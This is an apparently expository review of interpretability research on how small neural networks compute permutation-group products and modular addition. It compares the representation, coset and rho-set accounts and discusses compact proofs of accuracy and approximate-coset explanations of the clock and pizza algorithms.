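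For two of the 156 subgroups, $C_H$ is the same for every non-constant function. The subgroup that contains only the identity has cosets of one element each, so there is no variance within them and $C_H$ is 0. The whole group has a single coset, so $C_H$ is 1. The search must leave out the identity subgroup, because it would always give the lowest value. The paper doesn't mention this, but its results would make no sense otherwise, since they assign different subgroups to different neurons. Including the whole group does no harm, and its value explains why 1 is a natural threshold.

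The measure is also stricter than it looks because it adds the variances instead of averaging them. Almost any function would score below 1 if the variances were averaged. With the sum, a function scores below 1 only if the cosets explain more than 80 per cent of its variance for the five cosets of $S_4$, or more than 83 per cent for the six cosets of $F_{20}$.

A neuron that only used the standard irrep would usually fail this test. A random mixture of the 16 entries of the standard matrices scores about 3.75 on the cosets of $S_4$, because the cosets explain only a quarter of the mixture's variance on average. Stander and colleagues report that the preactivations of the overwhelming majority of neurons concentrate heavily on cosets. This is the best evidence in the paper because it distinguishes neurons that track cosets from those that only use the right irrep.

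### Removing neurons

The ablations are less informative. The researchers selected the neurons with more than 90 per cent of their strength in one irrep and either kept only those or removed them:

| Group | Networks | Accuracy with only the selected neurons | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_5$ | 107 | 98.2% | 8% |
| $S_6$ | 24 | 100% | 4% |

The network's performance clearly depends mostly on the selected neurons. But the researchers chose them by how strongly they concentrate on an irrep, not by how well they follow cosets. GCR also predicts that these neurons matter, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts.

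### The causal tests

Stander and colleagues then changed the inner workings of 128 trained $S_5$ networks of different sizes, without retraining them. They say that these tests are what convinced them of their account:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Flip the sign of the left input only | 0% | 22.39 |
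| Flip the sign of the right input only | 0% | 22.36 |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Noise with mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Noise with mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Noise with mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Noise with mean −1, standard deviation 1 | 98% | 0.0021 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

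The researchers swapped the embeddings to show that the left one encodes right cosets and the right one left cosets. But the network learns the two embeddings separately, and nothing makes their coordinates correspond, so a swap should break the network whatever algorithm it uses. The loss of 4.76 is also nearly the same as the loss from uniform guessing (4.79), which suggests that the neurons received hardly any usable signal.

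Flipping one sign turns $2 - 2 = 0$ into $2 + 2 = 4$, so neurons fire for products that are in their coset. The network penalises the right answer, and its accuracy drops to zero. Flipping both signs keeps the zeros and only swaps the positive and negative cases. The coset account predicts both results, but so does GCR. Replacing $\rho(a)$ with $-\rho(a)$ turns the matrix product into $-\rho(ab)$, which gives the right answer the lowest score instead of the highest. Flipping both signs leaves the product unchanged.

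The noise tests fit the coset account better than GCR. A positive shift pushes the neurons above zero when they should be inactive, so they count against the right answer. A negative shift makes them count against fewer of the wrong cosets, but other neurons can compensate. Accuracy fell to 88 per cent with the positive shift and only to 98 per cent with the negative one, as the coset account predicts. GCR doesn't predict which shift should do more harm, because it doesn't specify how the neurons for the larger irreps work.

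### Why the absolute value works better than ReLU

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss by a factor of about five million. In the coset account, this is because ReLU discards negative preactivations, so each neuron outputs zero for half of the products outside its coset. With the absolute value, each neuron outputs zero for products inside its coset and fires for all others, so it reliably tests whether a product is in the coset.

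Stander and colleagues call this a very strange property that GCR doesn't predict. That's true of GCR as a general claim, but not of the one multiplication circuit that Chughtai and colleagues worked out. Their four sign neurons compute

$$|s+t|-|s-t|=2st.$$

If we replace each ReLU with the absolute value, the same four neurons give $4st$, which is simply twice as much.

In general, only the absolute-value half of each ReLU helps pick out the product. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value removes the other half and doubles the useful one, which should roughly double the correct answer's lead over the others.

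Doubling the lead is enough to explain the size of the improvement. When a network is almost always right, its loss shrinks exponentially as the lead grows. If the runners-up are the ten permutations one swap away from the right answer, doubling the lead over them would reduce a loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to about 3.9 × 10⁻¹³. The researchers measured 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. The calculation is rough, since both losses are averages over networks of different sizes.

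The result shows that the networks rely on the absolute value inside ReLU, as the pizza networks do. It fits the coset account well but doesn't prove that the neurons track cosets.

### The four pieces of evidence for GCR

Stander and colleagues went through the four kinds of evidence that Chughtai and colleagues had given for GCR and compared them with their own findings:

| Evidence for GCR | What they found | Can the coset account explain it? |
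|---|---|---|
| Logits correlate with characters | Reproduced | Yes |
| Embeddings store representation matrices | Found only for the sign; otherwise only concentration on irreps | Yes, the concentration |
| Neurons multiply the matrices | Found only for the sign | Not needed |
| Removing the key parts ruins performance | Similar results with their own ablations | Yes |

Counting cosets can also produce the logits that had looked like direct evidence for characters. Suppose a network scores each answer $c$ by the number of cosets that contain both $ab$ and $c$. With the 25 cosets of $S_4$ and its conjugates, this is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. That equals the number of objects that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place, which is the standard character plus one. The right answer scores five and an answer one swap away scores three, a lead of 2, the same as in GCR.

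Stander and colleagues claim only that the count correlates with the character, but for a perfect count over these cosets the match is exact. A network could therefore produce the logits that GCR predicts without computing any traces. Real coset neurons don't count perfectly, because their outputs depend on how far apart the two values are. In the example above, a mismatch can give an output anywhere from 2 to 8. This could be why characters explained only 39 to 85 per cent of the variance in the logits of the $S_5$ networks without attention.

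The disagreement about the embeddings is partly about words. Chughtai and colleagues found that the embeddings of their main network fill all 16 dimensions of the standard irrep. A change of coordinates therefore recovers the standard matrices, whether or not the network uses them as matrices. It is more useful to ask which combinations of the 16 entries the neurons use. A generic combination takes a different value for each of the 120 permutations, while a neuron that tests for a coset of $S_4$ needs only five distinct values for each input.

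The same change of coordinates explains why Chughtai and colleagues could recover $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons' outputs. The 25 coset memberships of the product, written as a 5 × 5 grid with 1 for yes and 0 for no, form the permutation matrix of $ab$. This matrix splits into a constant and the standard irrep. Neurons that determine the 25 memberships therefore also determine the matrix of $ab$ in the standard irrep, even if they never multiply two matrices.

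Ordinary matrix multiplication would find the entry for "first place to fifth place" by adding five products, one for each place the object could be between the two shuffles. A coset neuron compares two numbers instead. Using coset neurons also solves the problem of having too few neurons, because 25 cosets at about four neurons each need about 100 neurons, and the main network used 119 for the standard irrep.

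### Evidence that favours cosets

Like the concentration of the preactivations, the output weights support the coset account. Neurons that test for the same coset have almost perfectly correlated output weights, apart from a few that signal that the product is in the coset instead of outside it. Neurons that use similar irreps but test for different cosets have correlations of only 0 to 50 per cent. An irrep-based description would put all these neurons in one group, but the coset account explains why they form smaller ones.

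Stander and colleagues also argue that there are far more subgroups than irreps, so there can't be exactly one circuit for each irrep. Their table mistakenly lists each subgroup count under the next larger group and gives counts of subgroup types in the row for irreps. The correct figures are 156 subgroups and 7 irreps for $S_5$, and 1,455 subgroups and 11 irreps for $S_6$. These make the contrast sharper, but they don't show on their own which subgroups the networks use.

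An undated blog post, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, reports that cosets add nothing to an explanation based on irreps in networks trained on two other groups. However, the tests covered only normal subgroups, so they exclude the kind of circuits described here for $S_4$.

### What remains of GCR and of weak universality

Stander and colleagues' work makes it hard to maintain that the $S_5$ networks multiply the standard matrices step by step. They described a simpler mechanism that accounts for the patterns in the neurons' inputs and needs fewer neurons, though they didn't prove that no neurons multiply the matrices. Their evidence is less decisive than they suggest, because several of their tests would have come out the same way under GCR.

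Both groups found the concentration on irreps, so the critique leaves that finding intact. Jeong and colleagues later showed that this concentration also matters during training. Using the $S_5$ set-up of Stander and colleagues, they restricted the embeddings to the 16 dimensions of one 4 × 4 irrep. The median number of steps needed to reach 95 per cent test accuracy fell from 64,050 to 150. This confirms that the irrep is important but doesn't show how the neurons use it, so the result fits either account.

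Networks trained from different seeds also still vary under the coset reading, so the case against strong universality stands. For weak universality to hold, coset circuits would have to be the family that all the networks share. Stander and colleagues say that every network they trained used the relationship between conjugate subgroups, but they also found many different circuits and describe the coset circuit only as the most common mechanism.

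The coset account has a narrower scope than GCR. Stander and colleagues studied only $S_5$ and $S_6$, while Chughtai and colleagues tested seven groups. Cosets can't explain addition modulo 113, because 113 is prime and so $C_{113}$ has no subgroups except the identity and the whole group. The coset account explains the permutation networks better, but it loses GCR's connection between permutations and modular addition. According to Jeong and colleagues, Wu and colleagues reconciled the two accounts in 2025.

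## A joint account of representations and cosets, tested by proofs of accuracy

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained the same kind of network as Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues. They concluded that both teams had described the neurons correctly but incompletely. Each neuron uses a single irrep and tracks cosets, but neither fact explains how the neurons together pick the right answer. They proposed a circuit that explains this, and tested it by using it to prove that a trained network is accurate, without running the network on every input.

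### Vectors that an irrep only permutes

The circuit uses a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep permute. Wu and colleagues call this set a rho-set. For the 2 × 2 irrep of $S_3$, one example is the three unit vectors that point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. A 120° rotation moves each vector to the next corner, and a reflection swaps two of them and leaves the third in place. Each corner vector has only three different images because one of the reflections leaves it in place, whereas a vector in general position has six, one for each element of $S_3$.

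In the same way, the irreps of $S_4$ and $A_5$ permute the 4 corners of a tetrahedron and the 12 corners of an icosahedron. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, plots both solids from vectors extracted from the weights of trained networks. For the standard irrep of $S_5$, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place.

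### The weights of a neuron

Two vectors $u$ and $v$ from the set, together with a direction $q$, determine all of a neuron's weights up to scale:

$$L(a)=u\cdot\rho(a)\,q,\qquad R(b)=-\,q\cdot\rho(b)\,v,\qquad U(c)=-\,u\cdot\rho(c)\,v.$$

$L$ and $R$ are what the two inputs add to the preactivation, and $U(c)$ is the output weight for answer $c$. All the neurons in a circuit share the same $q$, and there is one neuron for every ordered pair $(u,v)$. (Networks often have several neurons for one pair, but their combined strength is the same for every pair.) Adding up the neurons gives the circuit's score for $c$:

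$$f(c\mid a,b)=-\sum_{u,v}\big(u\cdot\rho(c)\,v\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[u\cdot\rho(a)\,q-q\cdot\rho(b)\,v\big].$$

A network can run several such circuits and add their scores.

Wu and colleagues found these formulas by looking more closely at the irreps. For the standard irrep of $S_5$, each set of weights is a combination of 16 matrix entries, so its coefficients form a 4 × 4 matrix. This matrix had rank one, so two vectors determine it. One vector was nearly the same for every neuron of the irrep, which gave $q$. The neurons' other vectors fell into tight clusters, and the irrep's matrices permuted the centres of these clusters.

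He and colleagues later proved that, in their idealised setting, training makes these matrices rank one and ties the output weights to the input weights. Their theorem treats each neuron separately, so it doesn't show that the vectors of different neurons form a rho-set.

### How cosets follow from the irrep

The matrices $\rho(a)$ are rotations and reflections, so $L(a)$ also equals $\rho(a^{-1})u\cdot q$. The vector $\rho(a^{-1})u$ is always in the rho-set. If the set has five vectors, $L$ can take at most five values, even though the group has 120 elements.

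The elements that leave $u$ in place form a subgroup, called the stabiliser of $u$. If $h$ is in this subgroup, then $a$ and $ha$ give the same value of $L$, so $L$ is constant on the subgroup's right cosets. Likewise, $R(b)$ depends only on $\rho(b)v$, so it is constant on the left cosets of the stabiliser of $v$. The two stabilisers are conjugate because some element of the group carries $u$ to $v$.

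Stander and colleagues found this pattern. In their example, a neuron compared two places by giving each place a number, and those numbers are the dot products of $q$ with the five vectors. The preactivation is zero when $\rho(ab)v=u$, meaning that the product moves the object in $v$'s place to $u$'s place. The output weight is lowest for answers that make the same move.

Neither of the two earlier observations implies the other. A character uses a single irrep, but the standard character of $S_5$ peaks only at the identity, so it can't be constant on cosets. The indicator function of a coset always contains a constant and often contains several irreps. For one type of 12-element subgroup of $S_5$, this function combines the standard irrep with a 5 × 5 one. Cosets alone therefore don't explain why each neuron uses a single irrep.

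Together, however, the two observations are enough to describe each set of input weights. Wu and colleagues prove that any function that uses one irrep and is constant on cosets must have the form of $L$ or $R$. Their new findings are that the output weights follow from the input weights, and that the neurons share one direction and cover every pair of vectors.

### Why the right answer scores highest

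$S_3$ gives a small example with only nine neurons. There is one corner vector for each of the three places, and $q$ is chosen so that its dot products with them are 1, 0 and −1. The corner vectors are unit vectors, and the dot product of two of them is 1 if they are the same and −1/2 if they differ. The output weight for each answer $c$ is therefore −1 on the three neurons with $\rho(c)v=u$ and +1/2 on the other six.

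For the right answer, $c=ab$, the three neurons with weight −1 have a preactivation of exactly zero. They output zero, so nothing lowers the right answer's score.

For a wrong answer, the preactivations of its three neurons also add up to zero, because each of the numbers 1, 0 and −1 is added once and subtracted once. But they aren't all zero here, so at least one is positive. That neuron fires and lowers the wrong answer's score.

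For the earlier example, where $a$ is ACB and $b$ is CAB, the nine neurons have a total output of 4:

| Answer | Output of the neurons that count against it | Output of the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA (right) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| ABC, CAB | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| BCA, BAC, ACB | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The same argument works for the five vectors of $S_5$, where any two different vectors have a dot product of −1/4. Wu and colleagues prove the result for irreps of this kind. Their proof doesn't cover the icosahedron, where the dot product depends on which two corners are chosen, and for such cases they offer only a heuristic argument.

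These scores aren't characters. GCR would give ABC, BCA and CAB the same score, but here two of them get 0.5 and the third gets −1. The character explains 80 per cent of the variance in the six scores. The same calculation for $S_5$, with an exact circuit on the five vectors, gives at most about 57 per cent for any direction $q$. This circuit's logits should therefore fit characters poorly, even without the unwanted terms that Chughtai and colleagues blamed for the poor fit.

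### Bi-equivariance

The sum in the circuit runs over all pairs of vectors, and $\rho(a^{-1})$ and $\rho(b)$ only permute the vectors. We can therefore rename $\rho(a^{-1})u$ as $u$ and $\rho(b)v$ as $v$ without changing the total:

$$f(c\mid a,b)=-\sum_{u,v}\big(u\cdot\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,v\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[q\cdot(u-v)\big].$$

The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $c=ab$. For the right answer, the first factor is therefore $u\cdot v$, which is largest when $u=v$. The ReLU is zero in those terms, which helps the right answer because the minus sign would otherwise make them count most against it.

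Wu and colleagues call a function of this kind bi-equivariant. Changing either input only moves the same scores to different answers. An $S_5$ network has about 1.7 million logits (14,400 input pairs × 120 answers), but if it is exactly bi-equivariant, they take at most 120 different values. The architecture doesn't guarantee bi-equivariance, which depends on all the neurons in a circuit sharing one $q$. If $q$ varied from pair to pair, the renaming would leave $a$ and $b$ inside the ReLU.

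The sign irrep needs only the pair of parity neurons that Stander and colleagues described, provided that the output bias (a fixed number added to each logit) cancels a leftover term. The score is then $s(a)\,s(b)\,s(c)$, where $s$ is the sign.

### Why networks favour some irreps

A complete circuit needs a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so the size of the smallest useful rho-set determines how many neurons it takes. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why networks learn the standard irrep of $S_5$ much more often than the other 4 × 4 irrep, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues:

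| Irrep of $S_5$ | Vectors in the smallest set | Neurons for a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 4 × 4 | 5 | 25 |
| One of the 5 × 5 irreps | 6 | 36 |
| The other 4 × 4 irrep | 10 | 100 |
| The other 5 × 5 irrep | 10 | 100 |
| 6 × 6 | 20 | 400 |

(One of the paper's own tables gives 12 vectors for the second 5 × 5 irrep. Another gives 10, which is correct because its stabiliser has 12 of the 120 elements.)

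The count also explains why none of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained learned the 6 × 6 irrep, since each had only 128 neurons. Wu and colleagues say that the ordering by set size matches how often networks learn each irrep. The match is weaker in the middle of the table. Chughtai and colleagues found the second 4 × 4 irrep and both 5 × 5 irreps at roughly equal rates, although one of these needs 36 neurons and the other two need 100.

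### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact proofs* are guarantees about a network that take less computation than running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) developed the method on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Researchers who understand how a network works should be able to take shortcuts when checking it.

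The check is a program called a verifier. It receives the network's weights, the group, and the proposed explanation, and it returns a percentage of input pairs that the network is certain to get right. This percentage must never exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. Two verifiers need no explanation. One always returns zero, and the other runs the network on every pair. A good explanation should let a verifier get close to the true accuracy in less time than running every pair takes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging explanations of networks, treats compact proofs as a way to assess both accuracy and simplicity.

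The verifier that Wu and colleagues wrote for rho-sets has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network whose weights follow the formulas exactly.
2. Compute the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer in the idealised network. Bi-equivariance makes this lead the same for every pair of inputs, so one pair is enough.
3. Use the weights to calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
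4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

Running the network on every pair of inputs takes time proportional to the cube of the group's size, while the verifier's time grows with the square. For $S_5$, the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average and the full run took 2.20 seconds, so the verifier was about three times as fast.

This comparison leaves out the time needed to find the explanation. The researchers extract the irreps and vectors automatically. Because the clustering is fragile, they repeat the extraction several times for each network and keep the version with the best bound. This is legitimate because every bound the verifier returns is valid.

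### Results for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with 128 neurons, on the same 40 per cent of the pairs in $S_5$, with different random starting weights. Their mean true accuracy was 100 per cent.

| Networks | Share of the 100 | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50.4% |
| Those that follow the rho-set account | 55% | 91.7% |
| Those that deviate from it | 45% | about 0% |

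(The last figure follows from the other two.) The guaranteed accuracy was near 100 per cent for roughly half of the networks and zero for most of the others.

The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. A different 45 per cent, shown in the last row, deviate from the account and got almost no guarantee. The remaining networks, about ten, seem to follow the account but received a weaker guarantee.

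The researchers found two kinds of deviation. In some networks, the direction $q$ varied among the neurons of an irrep, though the directions still all lay in a single plane. These networks also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

The main network of Chughtai and colleagues may be of this kind. The standard character explains at least 79 per cent of the variance in its logits that the sign leaves unexplained, well above the 57 per cent possible for an exact circuit on five vectors. Adding circuits with different directions would bring the scores closer to the character, but a circuit on a larger rho-set might do the same, so this explanation is only a guess.

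In other networks, some pairs $(u,v)$ had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular addition networks of Yip and colleagues approximate an integral.

Missing pairs were much more common in two other groups. On $S_4$, 48 per cent of the networks deviated from the account in one of the two ways, as did 78 per cent on $A_5$, though the verifier still produced useful bounds for some networks on each group. The researchers had tried to avoid missing pairs on $A_5$ by using 256 neurons and weaker weight decay, but this had little effect. They observe that the problem grows with the size of the rho-set relative to the group. The rho-set for $S_5$ has five vectors for 120 elements, whereas the icosahedron for $A_5$ has 12 corners for 60 elements. The paper's main results therefore come from a group, $S_5$, that suits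 the account unusually well.

The formulas for single neurons generalize better than the complete circuit. Wu and colleagues report that the rank-one matrices and the link between input and output weights appear in every group they examined whose irreps can all be written with real numbers. Where an irrep needs complex numbers, the matrices have rank two, and the researchers suspect that the network runs the same circuit in complex form.

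That form would have to change for modular addition. Modulo 113, every vector on a circle has 113 different images, so a complete circuit would need 12,769 neurons, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues had 512. The joint account connects irreps to cosets, but it doesn't restore the link between permutations and modular addition that made GCR attractive.

### Why the earlier accounts gave no useful bound

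Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier for the coset account, but its lower bound on accuracy was zero for every network. Under this account, the two input weights cancel when the product is in a neuron's coset, but the weights for the other cosets are unspecified. They could nearly cancel there too, and the neuron would then barely respond to wrong products. The account also requires the output weights to be lower inside the coset than outside it, but doesn't specify by how much.

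A verifier has to assume the worst about anything that an explanation leaves open. The idealised networks had a positive lead, but the limit on how far the real logits could differ from the idealised ones was larger than that lead. The coset account also leaves out the output bias, so the researchers trained networks without one to give the account a fairer test, but the bound was still zero.

The paper doesn't describe a separate verifier for GCR. One seems hard to build, because the first step is to construct an idealised network from the explanation, and GCR doesn't explain what the ReLUs do.

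Wu and colleagues also question the causal tests that had convinced Stander and colleagues. They repeated them on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53, which can't use coset circuits because 53 is prime:

| Change | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 | Accuracy, $S_5$ (Stander and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 1% |
| Flip the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
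| Flip both signs | 99.69% | 100% |
| Noise with mean 1 | 49.8% | 88% |
| Noise with mean −1 | 83.17% | 98% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |

The new networks had trained for less time and were more sensitive to noise, but every change had an effect in the same direction. This undermines the noise tests in particular, because the greater harm from a positive shift, which had seemed to favour cosets over GCR, also appears in networks that have no cosets to detect. It doesn't affect the better evidence for cosets, which is the way the neurons' inputs group the permutations.

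### What a failed bound shows

A verifier can return a useless bound because the explanation is wrong for that network or because the proof method is too weak. For the coset account, the weak proof method seems to be mostly responsible. The networks do track cosets, and this even follows from the rho-set account. Wu and colleagues accept that a poor bound isn't strong evidence against an explanation, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

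Proofs are especially vulnerable to many small errors. A trained weight never matches its formula exactly, and if no pattern is found in the differences, the bound has to allow for all of them pushing the logits in the most harmful direction. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle. Yip and colleagues' bounds for modular addition were also very loose, although their explanation was good. The same problem may explain the weaker guarantees in the $S_5$ study for the ten or so networks that follow the account. Even for networks that fit the account, Wu and colleagues couldn't get a meaningful bound on the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its answers.

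For the other 45 networks, the failed proofs revealed gaps in the explanation. The researchers found the varying directions and the missing pairs only because they had tried and failed to prove that these networks were accurate. All 100 networks used single irreps and tracked cosets, so the measurements in the earlier papers would not have distinguished these 45 from the other 55.

A tight bound is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the idealised circuit is close enough to the real network to account for its answers. A separate test supports this. When the researchers replaced all the weights with their idealised versions in the networks that follow the account, the loss fell every time, so the small differences between the real weights and the formulas were not helping.

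The method is also laborious. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which applies compact proofs to another interpretability tool, says the main bottleneck for larger models is that researchers have had to write each proof by hand.

### How far the account reaches

The 100 networks had the same architecture and training data, so the differences between them must come from their random starting weights. That makes them a good test of universality. Whether they learned the same algorithm depends on the level of description, because every network had neurons that each use one irrep and track cosets, but only about half demonstrably combined those neurons into the complete circuit.

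The 45 per cent of networks with strong guarantees is a minimum, since a better proof method could raise the figure for the same networks. The 55 per cent that pass inspection is probably a better estimate of how many run the circuit, but this is still far from all of them, and on $A_5$ the figure falls to 22 per cent.

The remaining networks haven't necessarily learned a different algorithm. A network whose neurons use slightly different directions, or that lacks some of the pairs, could be running a rougher version of the same circuit, or it could be relying on something nobody has described yet. The conference version's title, which describes a step "towards" a unified understanding, fits this evidence better than the first version's, which presented the unification as done.

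## Are clock and pizza one algorithm? Approximate cosets and the shape of representations

Wu and colleagues' circuit doesn't extend to addition modulo 113, which has no useful cosets. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tried to connect modular addition with the permutation groups again by loosening the definition of a coset. They argue that clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention all run the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The first version appeared in May 2025, and the NeurIPS version from that year makes the same central claims.

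### From remainders to waves

Since 91 = 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 share no factors, a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine it modulo 91, by the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a sum leaves remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, so the method finds the answer by intersecting cosets, as the coset circuits in permutation networks do.

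Waves can carry the same information. At frequency 7, the number $x$ is $7x/91 = x/13$ of the way round the circle, so numbers with the same remainder modulo 13 share a position. Frequency 13 does the same for remainders modulo 7. If a network used just these two waves, the right answer would score 2, but its lead would be small. For example, if the right answer is 10, then 24 scores 1.89, because it has the same remainder modulo 7 and is one step away on the circle of 13. Exact cosets therefore don't guarantee a large lead when a network scores answers with waves instead of yes-or-no tests.

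The researchers had expected networks with composite moduli to use the exact theorem, but they often found only one frequency that matched a factor of the modulus, alongside others that didn't. The neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike, so the researchers looked for a definition that covered both.

### Simple neurons and approximate cosets

They model each neuron as a *simple neuron*, which receives one wave in $a$ and one wave in $b$, both at the same frequency $f$. With $w = 2\pi f/n$ for modulus $n$, its preactivation and its output weight for answer $c$ are

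$$\cos(w(a-s_A))+\cos(w(b-s_B)),\qquad \alpha\cos(w(c-s_A-s_B)).$$

The neuron responds most strongly when $a=s_A$ and $b=s_B$, and it then gives the most support to the answer $s_A+s_B$. The positive number $\alpha$ sets the strength of that support.

To compare neurons of different frequencies, the researchers reorder the numbers. If $f$ and $n$ share no factor, some step size $d$ satisfies $fd \equiv 1$ modulo $n$. Going through the numbers in the order $0, d, 2d, \ldots$ then moves one position round the circle at a time, which turns a wave of frequency $f$ into a wave of frequency 1. The researchers did this for a neuron from a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a network with neuron layers but no attention) and one from each of Zhong and colleagues' Models A and B. All three looked alike, which shows that they were already close to pure waves, since this reordering makes any pure waves look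 alike.

Frequency 11 shows the difference between exact and approximate cosets. Modulo 66, it gives every multiple of 6 the same value. Modulo 67, which is prime, each further multiple of 6 is another 1/67 of a turn away:

| Number | $\cos(2\pi\cdot 11x/66)$ | $\cos(2\pi\cdot 11x/67)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.982 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.892 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.592 |

Modulo 66, the multiples of 6 form a true coset of 11 numbers, and the wave is positive on three of the six such cosets. Modulo 67, the wave is positive on a run of 33 numbers, from 16 steps on one side of 0 to 16 steps on the other, where each step adds or subtracts 6. An approximate coset is a run like this, of numbers that are neighbours after the reordering.

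In the proposed algorithm, a network learns a modest number of frequencies. At each frequency, a group of neurons gives high scores to the answers close to the right one on that frequency's circle. The output layer adds up these scores, and the right answer gets the highest total because it is the only one that scores high at every frequency.

### How many frequencies are enough

The paper includes a theorem about the number of frequencies. It assumes that the network's score for each answer is a sum of $m$ equally strong cosines with randomly chosen frequencies, so the right answer scores $m$. For a margin parameter $\delta$ and a success probability $\rho$, both between 0 and 1, the condition is

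$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

If $m$ meets it, then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than $\delta m$.

For $n=113$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, $m$ must be greater than 5.18. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies, and the networks they trained from four other seeds used three or four.

This looks like a close match, but that depends on the choice of $\delta$ and $\rho$. With $\rho=0.99$ and $\delta=0.3$, the same formula gives 13 frequencies. The researchers say it isn't clear which values best describe real networks.

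The condition is also only sufficient, so a network can do well with fewer frequencies. With equal weights, the main network's five frequencies give the right answer a lead of 2.41 out of 5, almost five times the margin that $\delta=0.1$ requires. The lead may be this large partly because training doesn't pick frequencies completely at random. Across 100,000 MLPs trained modulo 91, networks with frequency 2 were less likely to also have frequencies 1 or 4. A frequency and its double both score some of the same wrong answers almost as high as the right one, so avoiding such pairs should increase the lead.

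The proof is heuristic. It replaces each cosine with an approximation that slightly overstates the lead, and a later simplification errs in the other direction. Without that simplification, the argument gives a success probability of 97 per cent for five frequencies, 89 per cent for four and 56 per cent for three. The counts in the 113 networks are therefore plausible under the theorem, but they are only a weak test of it.

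The growth in the number of frequencies with the modulus $n$ is a better test. At $\delta=0.1$, doubling the modulus adds only about 0.6 to the required number of frequencies. The researchers trained MLPs on moduli from 3 to 4,999, and transformers with constant and ordinary attention on moduli from 7 to 4,013. In all three cases, a logarithmic curve fitted the number of learned frequencies very well. But the researchers also changed the training settings as the modulus grew. In the MLPs, for example, weight decay fell by a factor of 10,000 between the smallest and largest moduli, so the modulus may not be the only cause of the trend.

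MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are a clear exception, since they learn all of the roughly $n/2$ frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful. The researchers who discovered this transition say they don't know why it happens. The theorem can't explain it, because it shows that a few frequencies are enough, not that a network will learn only a few. The number also varies among networks with trainable embeddings. Chughtai and colleagues counted 10 to 15 frequencies in their attention-free networks for addition modulo 113, although some of these may have been by-products of others.

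### How well single waves fit

The researchers trained 500 one-hidden-layer networks modulo 59 for each architecture and width, with between 512 and roughly 16,000 neurons. A single wave in each input fitted most preactivations well. Narrower networks often had a second, weaker frequency, which faded as the width increased. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, by a different group, also reports neurons that each follow a single frequency.

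They then tested networks with one to four layers over a wide range of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds for each combination. They replaced the neurons' preactivations with the fitted waves, and a combination passed only if all ten networks stayed perfectly accurate. In MLPs, sums of waves in $a$ and waves in $b$ were enough at every layer for a large part of this range. In transformers, these sums were enough only in the first layer. Later layers also needed waves in $a+b$, which are the products that the clock algorithm computes.

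In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues contrast the first-layer result with the degree-2 polynomials that Nanda and colleagues fitted to neurons. Both fits can be right. The polynomials describe the neurons' outputs after ReLU, while the new fits describe their preactivations, and ReLU turns a sum of two waves into something that contains products.

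Some neurons don't fit the simple model. About a quarter of the 100,000 MLPs trained modulo 91 had what the researchers call fine-tuning neurons, which combine several multiples of one frequency. These neurons don't seem to matter much. In one network with two groups of four such neurons, deleting either group barely changed the accuracy.

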